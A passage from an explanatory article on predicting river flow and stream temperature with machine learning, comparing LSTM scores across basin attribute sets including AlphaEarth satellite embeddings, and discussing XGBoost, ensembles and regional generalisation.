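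They otherwise kept the set-up of their earlier test, which used LSTMs with 15 forcings on 531 basins and held out a random fifth of the basins at a time.

| Attributes | Number | Median NSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.634 |
| Coordinates | 4 | 0.664 |
| MODIS | 49 | 0.668 |
| Weather summaries | 32 | 0.673 |
| Elevation and area | 11 | 0.678 |
| MODIS, elevation and area, weather, coordinates | 96 | 0.694 |
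| Usual CAMELS attributes | 27 | 0.696 |
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 0.705 |
| AlphaEarth, elevation and area | 75 | 0.717 |
| AlphaEarth, elevation and area, weather, coordinates | 111 | 0.718 |

The largest set did best. It had four times as many attributes as the usual one and no information on soil or rock. But most of its gain over AlphaEarth alone came from the 11 numbers for elevation and area, and the other 36 added almost nothing.

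The improvement over the usual attributes is also uncertain. A statistical test comparing the scores of the largest set with those of the usual one gave a p-value of 0.061, just above the standard 0.05 threshold. For AlphaEarth alone, the p-value was 0.364. Qu and colleagues found that AlphaEarth raised scores much more, from 0.553 to 0.612, but their LSTMs performed worse overall.

Changing the network made less difference. Adding a layer that first condenses the attributes to 50 numbers raised the score of the largest set from 0.718 to 0.721, but lowered that of the usual attributes from 0.696 to 0.687. The preprint's abstract gives the best median as 0.726, the figure cited earlier, but 0.721 is safer because it appears in both the results table and the conclusion.

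The test used random hold-out, so it doesn't show whether the larger set would help in a new region. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the four coordinate numbers achieved almost half the gain of the usual 27 attributes, presumably by serving as labels. AlphaEarth's numbers may partly serve as labels too, since neighbouring basins tend to look alike from space.

Satellite embeddings may also transfer better than the usual attributes, because the same satellites cover the whole world. The embeddings are available even in countries without good soil maps, and their values should be comparable across regions. But satellites mostly measure the surface, while groundwater seems to have caused much of the trouble in the Southwest. Heudorfer and colleagues found that their LSTMs used fewer dimensions of their memory for dry basins than for wet ones, and suspect that the inputs contain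 too little information about how dry basins work. The satellite images are also much newer than the flow records in the test, which end in 1999, so some of the land may have changed.

A test on the seven regions would answer the question more directly. It would take seven training runs per attribute set and seed instead of five, so the extra compute is hardly an obstacle.

### The case for simpler models

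Varadharajan and colleagues look for the most accurate predictions that need the fewest inputs, rather than adding more data, because many useful inputs aren't widely available. In their 2025 conference talk on stream temperature at unmonitored sites, they compared an LSTM, two other kinds of neural network and XGBoost. XGBoost was the most accurate, which led them to ask whether such predictions need deep learning. However, its predictions varied less than those of the neural networks, so averaging several XGBoost models can improve accuracy less, and disagreement between them is a weaker warning of error.

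Berkeley Lab's *improving water quality predictions with machine learning* (2025), a summary of the published study by Willard and Varadharajan, reports that ensembles gave better predictions in every case. The best ensembles varied the inputs or combined different kinds of model, and this held for extreme temperatures as well as average ones.

This advice seems to conflict with the AlphaEarth results, where a set of 111 attributes did best, but the advice is for predicting stream temperature and those results are for river flow. Stream temperature largely follows the weather, so a short list of attributes can be almost as good as a long one. Willard and Varadharajan found larger errors at sites affected by dams or deep groundwater, where the weather matters less. River flow depends more on the land, so a fuller description of the land is more likely to improve predictions.

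Averaging several small models with different attributes can also use more information than any one of them while limiting the damage from a bad attribute. If an attribute appears in only one of five models and shifts that model's prediction by 10 units, the average shifts by 2. If the shift is an error and the other models are right, the squared error is 4 instead of 100. But if the shift is a needed correction, the ensemble makes only a fifth of it. Putting the attribute in more of the models increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, so an attribute with a similar effect in every held-out region could go into most of them, and a doubtful one into one or two. The model could also predict a doubtful attribute instead of taking it as input, as In-N-Out does.
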